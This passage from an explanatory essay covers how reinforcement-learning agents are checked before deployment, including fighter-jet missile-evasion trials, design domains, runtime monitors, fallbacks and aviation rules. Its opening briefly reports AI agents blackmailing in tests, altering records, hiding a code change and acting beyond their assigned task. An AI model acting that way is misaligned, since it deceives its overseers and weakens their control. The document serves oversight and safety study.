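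Training these models on a test makes its results less informative, as it does for agents retrained on their known failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios similar to the blackmail test and then almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. Other kinds of failure also remained after the blackmail problem had largely gone. In a study that Anthropic published in summer 2026, agents in simulated workplaces altered records and hid a change to some code.

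In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had acted outside their assigned task. Checking only whether an agent finished its task would miss much of such behaviour, so an evaluator needs a record of everything the agent did, including the commands it ran, the files it changed and the messages it sent.

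## What should be checked before such an agent is deployed?

Before an agent is deployed, someone has to decide where it may operate, what it may do there, and who or what takes over when it goes wrong. Have Remy, a US Air Force project, had to settle these questions for a fighter aircraft with two people on board. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects division, on agents that manoeuvre the aircraft away from incoming missiles.

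### From simulator to cockpit

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents, according to the magazine Aerospace America, and engineers ran them through simplified, randomised missile attacks in simulation. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) mentions billions of simulated missions. Neither account names the learning algorithm, though practice on that scale is typical of reinforcement learning. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, said the team hoped the real aircraft's dynamics would fall within the range the randomisation had covered.

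The best agents moved up through three increasingly realistic levels of simulation. At the highest level, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents fly the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air. At least five agents then flew a modified F-16, the X-62A VISTA, against simulated missiles on about six flights in autumn 2025. The crew took off by hand, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and handed over control. They took back control when the agent dodged the missile, was hit or exceeded a safety limit.

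The agents mostly did what the crew expected, such as rolling 180° and pulling, or weaving. But one agent turned left by banking right and pushing, which lifted the crew out of their seats and ended in a dive.

This does produce a left turn. A pilot normally banks towards the turn and pulls, so that the wings' lift draws the aircraft round. Pushing reverses the lift. Let φ be the angle of bank to the right and n the lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. Leaving out thrust and drag, and measuring in g,

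acceleration to the right = n × sin φ

upward acceleration = n × cos φ − 1.

With a 45° bank to the right and n = −1, the aircraft accelerates left at 0.7 g and down at 1.7 g. A conventional level turn, with a 45° bank to the left and n = 1.41, gives 1 g to the left and no descent. (These are illustrative figures, not measurements from the flight.)

The turn surprised the pilots, but the agent may have practised it in simulation. Or the real aircraft may have responded differently from the simulated one, and the agent was reacting to the difference. Lockheed Martin's engineers could recreate behaviour from the flights in simulation, so this can be checked. If the agent banks right and pushes from the same starting point in the simulator, the difference did not cause the manoeuvre. Engineers could then search the training log to see how often the agent had practised it.

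The participants told Aerospace America that they wanted to know whether their training method would carry over from simulation to flight, and all agreed that it had. They were not trying to show that the agents could dodge every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. Lockheed Martin describes "robust sim-to-real transfer" in over 100 test points, but gives no success rate or measure of how closely the flights matched the simulations. Split evenly among five agents, 100 test points would be 20 each, and even 20 successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of 14%. The Aviationist notes that it is unclear whether the team kept retraining the agents between flights. If it did, each version had even fewer trials.

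The work has since moved closer to combat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the X-62A flew 27 AI-controlled intercepts against a live target in eight flights, using an operational sensor. In November 2026, Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* reported that Saab had flown its own agents on the Gripen E, an operational fighter, and was now testing them in a broader range of scenarios.

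### Writing down where the agent may operate

An *operational design domain* lists the conditions in which a system is approved to operate. For a missile-evasion agent, it might cover altitude, speed, fuel load, the number and type of missiles, and the state of the sensors. Engineers test the agent across all the listed conditions, and the crew keeps it switched off outside them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also uses these lists to make up for missing traceability. Engineers can trace conventional aircraft software back to written requirements, but they cannot trace the numbers in a neural network this way. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary of a draft EASA paper, the agency treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. The developer shows that an output occurred within conditions the system can handle, instead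 of showing which requirement produced it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EASA gives developers little help with drawing up the list.

A list of approved conditions is of little use if they can't be checked in flight. For example, a crew under attack cannot confirm that the missiles "turn no faster than those in the tests", even if that limit describes the evidence accurately. A list may also omit something that never varied in training, such as the lamps on a drone's gates. And if it gives a separate range for each condition, it includes combinations that nobody has tested. The simulated robots with altered mass and friction did worst in such combinations.

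The list also restricts only conditions, so an agent can still bank right and push the nose down at an approved altitude and speed. To prevent that, engineers need to limit behaviour as well, such as by setting a minimum height or a maximum negative g.

### Proving part of it

Formal verification proves mathematically that a model of a system has some property for every input in a stated range. Take the drone from earlier, which the wind pushes up to 10 cm off its line at each step and which corrects a fraction k of its error. Suppose k can be anything from 0.6 to 1.4. After each correction, at most 40% of the old error remains. If the error is no more than 17 cm now, then at the next step it is at most

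0.4 × 17 + 10 = 16.8 cm.

A drone that starts within 17 cm of its line therefore stays within 17 cm for any number of steps and any sequence of gusts up to that strength, which no number of test flights could establish.

The proof holds only if its assumptions are true. For example, if a heavy load reduces k to 0.5, a steady wind will push the drone 20 cm off its line. Neural networks make the mathematics much harder, because software has to bound the network's output over every range of inputs and then follow those bounds through the dynamics. The bounds usually loosen at each step, so the proof can fail even when the controller is safe. Someone also has to write the property as a formula, which is harder for "evade the missile", because it requires a model of the missile, than for a simple limit such as "never command more than 2 negative g", which is also easy to enforce.

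Engineers may get more from verifying the simpler parts around the policy, especially the part that takes over from it.

### A monitor and a fallback

A *runtime monitor* is a separate check that runs during deployment and hands control to a fallback when the system crosses a limit. Fighter aircraft already have one for human pilots, called Auto GCAS, which rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up when it is about to hit the ground. Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares Have Remy with Auto GCAS, which the Air Force fielded in 2014 to prevent crashes when, for example, a pilot is short of oxygen.

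The monitor has to act while the fallback can still recover the aircraft. Suppose the aircraft is diving at 45° and 200 m/s, losing about 140 m of height every second. If the fallback takes one second to roll upright and then loses another 300 m pulling out, the monitor must act at 440 m or higher. If the agent has left the aircraft upside down and rolling upright takes two seconds, the minimum is 580 m. A limit based on conventional manoeuvres could therefore be too low for an agent that flies unconventional ones, but raising the limit would interrupt more dives that would have ended safely.

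A fallback controller is not always safer than the policy it would replace. In *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking*, Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez (2026) trained a policy to dock a simulated refuelling spacecraft within 17 operational limits. The policy docked in 78.7% of episodes. A conventional controller docked every time, but it breached limits on 33.1% of steps, about three times the policy's rate. Handing over to that controller would make both docking and a breach more likely. The published design has no monitor. Because the policy fails to dock in about one attempt in five, a real spacecraft would need at least a safe way to back off.

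Monitors also miss an agent that pursues the wrong goal while staying within its limits. For example, a delivery drone that lands gently beside a mast instead of on the pad breaks no limit on speed or tilt. Out-of-distribution detectors can trigger additional handovers of control, but false alarms would make these too frequent.

In Have Remy, the crew served as the fallback. They were test pilots watching for trouble, and an ordinary pilot at the end of a long mission may react more slowly. In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), OJ Sanchez, who heads Skunk Works, also described possible use on uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft would need an automatic fallback in place of the crew.

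### Asking for help

An agent could also ask for help before anything goes wrong. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in the game CoinRun (*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, 2024). Agents trained with the coin at the far right of each level ignore it when it is placed elsewhere. The researchers trained a second agent with the coin in varied places, to stand in for a human supervisor. The original agent then played 1,000 levels with the coin moved, and the second agent chose the action whenever the original agent's uncertainty about what to do passed a threshold.

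Help always increased the average score, but the agent usually asked for it too late. It asked most often at the far right wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it reached the coin. Asking at random worked better than asking based on any of the five measures of the agent's uncertainty, and about as well as using a detector of unusual observations. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because more of them came early. An agent that asks at random on 10% of steps has an 88% chance of asking at least once in the 20 steps before it reaches the coin.

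To see how much the timing could improve, the team trained two more networks on the test levels themselves to time the requests. This would not be possible in a real deployment, where nobody has the test conditions in advance. The network that received the game's images triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the original agent's internal features triggered them less often with the coin present (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to respond to ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

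An agent's own uncertainty is a poor guide to whether it has the right goal, so the rule for when it asks for help should use information from outside the policy, such as the raw camera image or the list of approved conditions. Help also has to arrive in time. The game paused until the supervisor answered, but a missile-evasion agent could not pause an attack, so it would have to get any help beforehand.

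### Releasing in stages

Engineers can limit the harm from failures that these safeguards miss by giving the agent more freedom gradually. Have Remy did this with three levels of simulation and with crewed flights against imaginary missiles. A further stage might be *shadow operation*, in which the agent calculates commands while a pilot or an existing controller flies the aircraft. EASA's draft allows for this, according to mefby.

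Shadow operation is safe, but it cannot show where the agent's own commands would have led, because the aircraft follows only the pilot's commands. An agent that agrees with the pilot on 99% of commands could still crash because of the other 1% if it were flying.

Promoting the highest scorers from one simulator to the next carries a different risk, because an agent that does well in simulation may fail in the real world. The walking robot, for example, bounded well in simulation but failed on real ramps. The Have Remy tests reduced this risk by trying several agents in flight.

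At every stage, the log should record the agent's observations and commands, the software version, and each handover with its cause. Engineers can then replay a strange event, as Lockheed Martin's engineers did. Those engineers could also send a revised agent to the aircraft within hours. Quick repairs are useful in testing, but each one produces a new policy, and trials of the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. Logging also gives no warning of a rare failure that causes a crash the first time it occurs.

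Someone then has to assemble the evidence from all these stages. One way is to use AMLAS-RL, the method that Imrie and colleagues demonstrated on their simulated delivery vehicle, to build a structured safety argument and revise it as the design changes.

### What the rules cover

No binding European rule yet sets out how to certify an agent trained by reinforcement learning for civil aircraft. In November 2025 EASA proposed general specifications for AI that assists people or works alongside them. They cover supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that reinforcement learning is to follow later. The public comment period closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded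 to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the specifications to particular parts of aviation.

EASA's guidance now covers more than its rules do. When *Certification of Reinforcement Learning Applications for Air Transport Operations* (Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos, 2024) proposed a way to certify reinforcement-learning agents, the guidance did not cover them. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that covers both these agents and operations with no person present (EASA, 2026). The draft is not binding, and consultation on it ran until 12 August.

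EASA's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026), a September summary of the framework, calls for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within its declared domain. It suggests that regulators ask what the system should not be used for, whether tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour in service. It also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

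The main industry standard, a joint project of SAE International and EUROCAE, is narrower. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, the first issue covers only supervised models that do not change in service, and the second will address reinforcement learning. Most policies in this field also stay fixed after training, so they already meet the condition about change in service. The harder problem is that a reinforcement-learning agent generates its own training data by acting, so there is no labelled dataset to check for gaps.

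The first issue also excludes functions at levels A and B on aviation's scale of A to E, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. An agent with full control of an airliner would be excluded on both grounds. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists ED-324 as under development, and the EUROCAE working group's page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

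The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) applies to weapons that can select and engage targets without further human action, however their software was trained. It would cover an agent that chose a target and fired, but probably not one that only dodges missiles. The 2023 version requires tests to ensure that these weapons function as anticipated in realistic conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that operators and commanders must also have training that helps them understand the system's "functioning, capabilities, and limitations". The department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building the system.

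These requirements may be changing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. One aim, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of a revision that compresses testing. The 90 days ended on 3 September, so a developer should confirm which version is in force.

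### May anyone rely on a good surprise?

If further tests found that banking right and pushing escapes some missiles that a conventional left turn does not, engineers would have to decide what to do with that result. Have Remy did not show such an advantage.

Those who would keep the manoeuvre can argue that people train agents by trial and error largely to find such behaviour. If engineers remove every behaviour that nobody requested, they will have an expensive copy of a conventional controller. Removal can also make the agent less safe. The humanoid that hopped along a row of stones avoided a fall with a movement its reward discouraged, and it might have fallen if hopping had been forbidden. On this view, a surprising behaviour is a reason to test more. Engineers would reproduce it in simulation, find the conditions that lead to it, measure how well it works there and search for failures,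 then add those conditions to the approved domain. EASA's draft partly supports this view, if mefby's summary is right, because a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for a requirement one assurance level lower, within limits.

Ordinary aviation practice supports removing or limiting unexpected behaviour, even when it is useful. Engineers trace aircraft software to its requirements, and when they find code that serves none, they remove it or justify keeping it, because nobody has analysed what else it might do. The draft ARP6983 / ED-324 similarly aims to limit "unintended behaviors". Even a welcome surprise means that the engineers mispredicted the agent, and the rest of their safety argument depends on the same kind of prediction. The training that produced a useful manoeuvre may also have produced a harmful one that has not appeared yet. If engineers have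 seen ten unrelated surprises, all harmless, up to 26% of the agent's surprises could still be harmful, at 95% confidence. Other people also plan around what an aircraft normally does, so a sudden dive that escapes a missile might hit another aircraft flying below.

The second argument is stronger for an agent about to be deployed, but it doesn't justify removing everything unplanned. Engineers can permit a surprising manoeuvre without depending on it if it stays within tested limits on behaviour, the fallback can recover from any point in it, and it doesn't endanger anyone nearby. The turn over Edwards was tolerable in a test with a simulated missile and a crew ready to take over, but engineers would have to ban the same turn in close formation until someone had tested it there.

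Relying on the manoeuvre requires more evidence. Suppose an agent escapes 80% of simulated missiles with conventional manoeuvres, and 90% when it is also allowed to bank right and push. If only a handful of real flights have included that turn, mission planners should assume 80% until flight tests of the turn support the higher figure.

A surprise is easier to accept when only the conditions are new. If the heating controller trained at 22°C also holds 18°C, its behaviour isn't strange. Its engineers can test it at several set-points between the two, in mild and cold weather, and extend the approved range to 18°C if it performs well. They would need to test it separately at 16°C.
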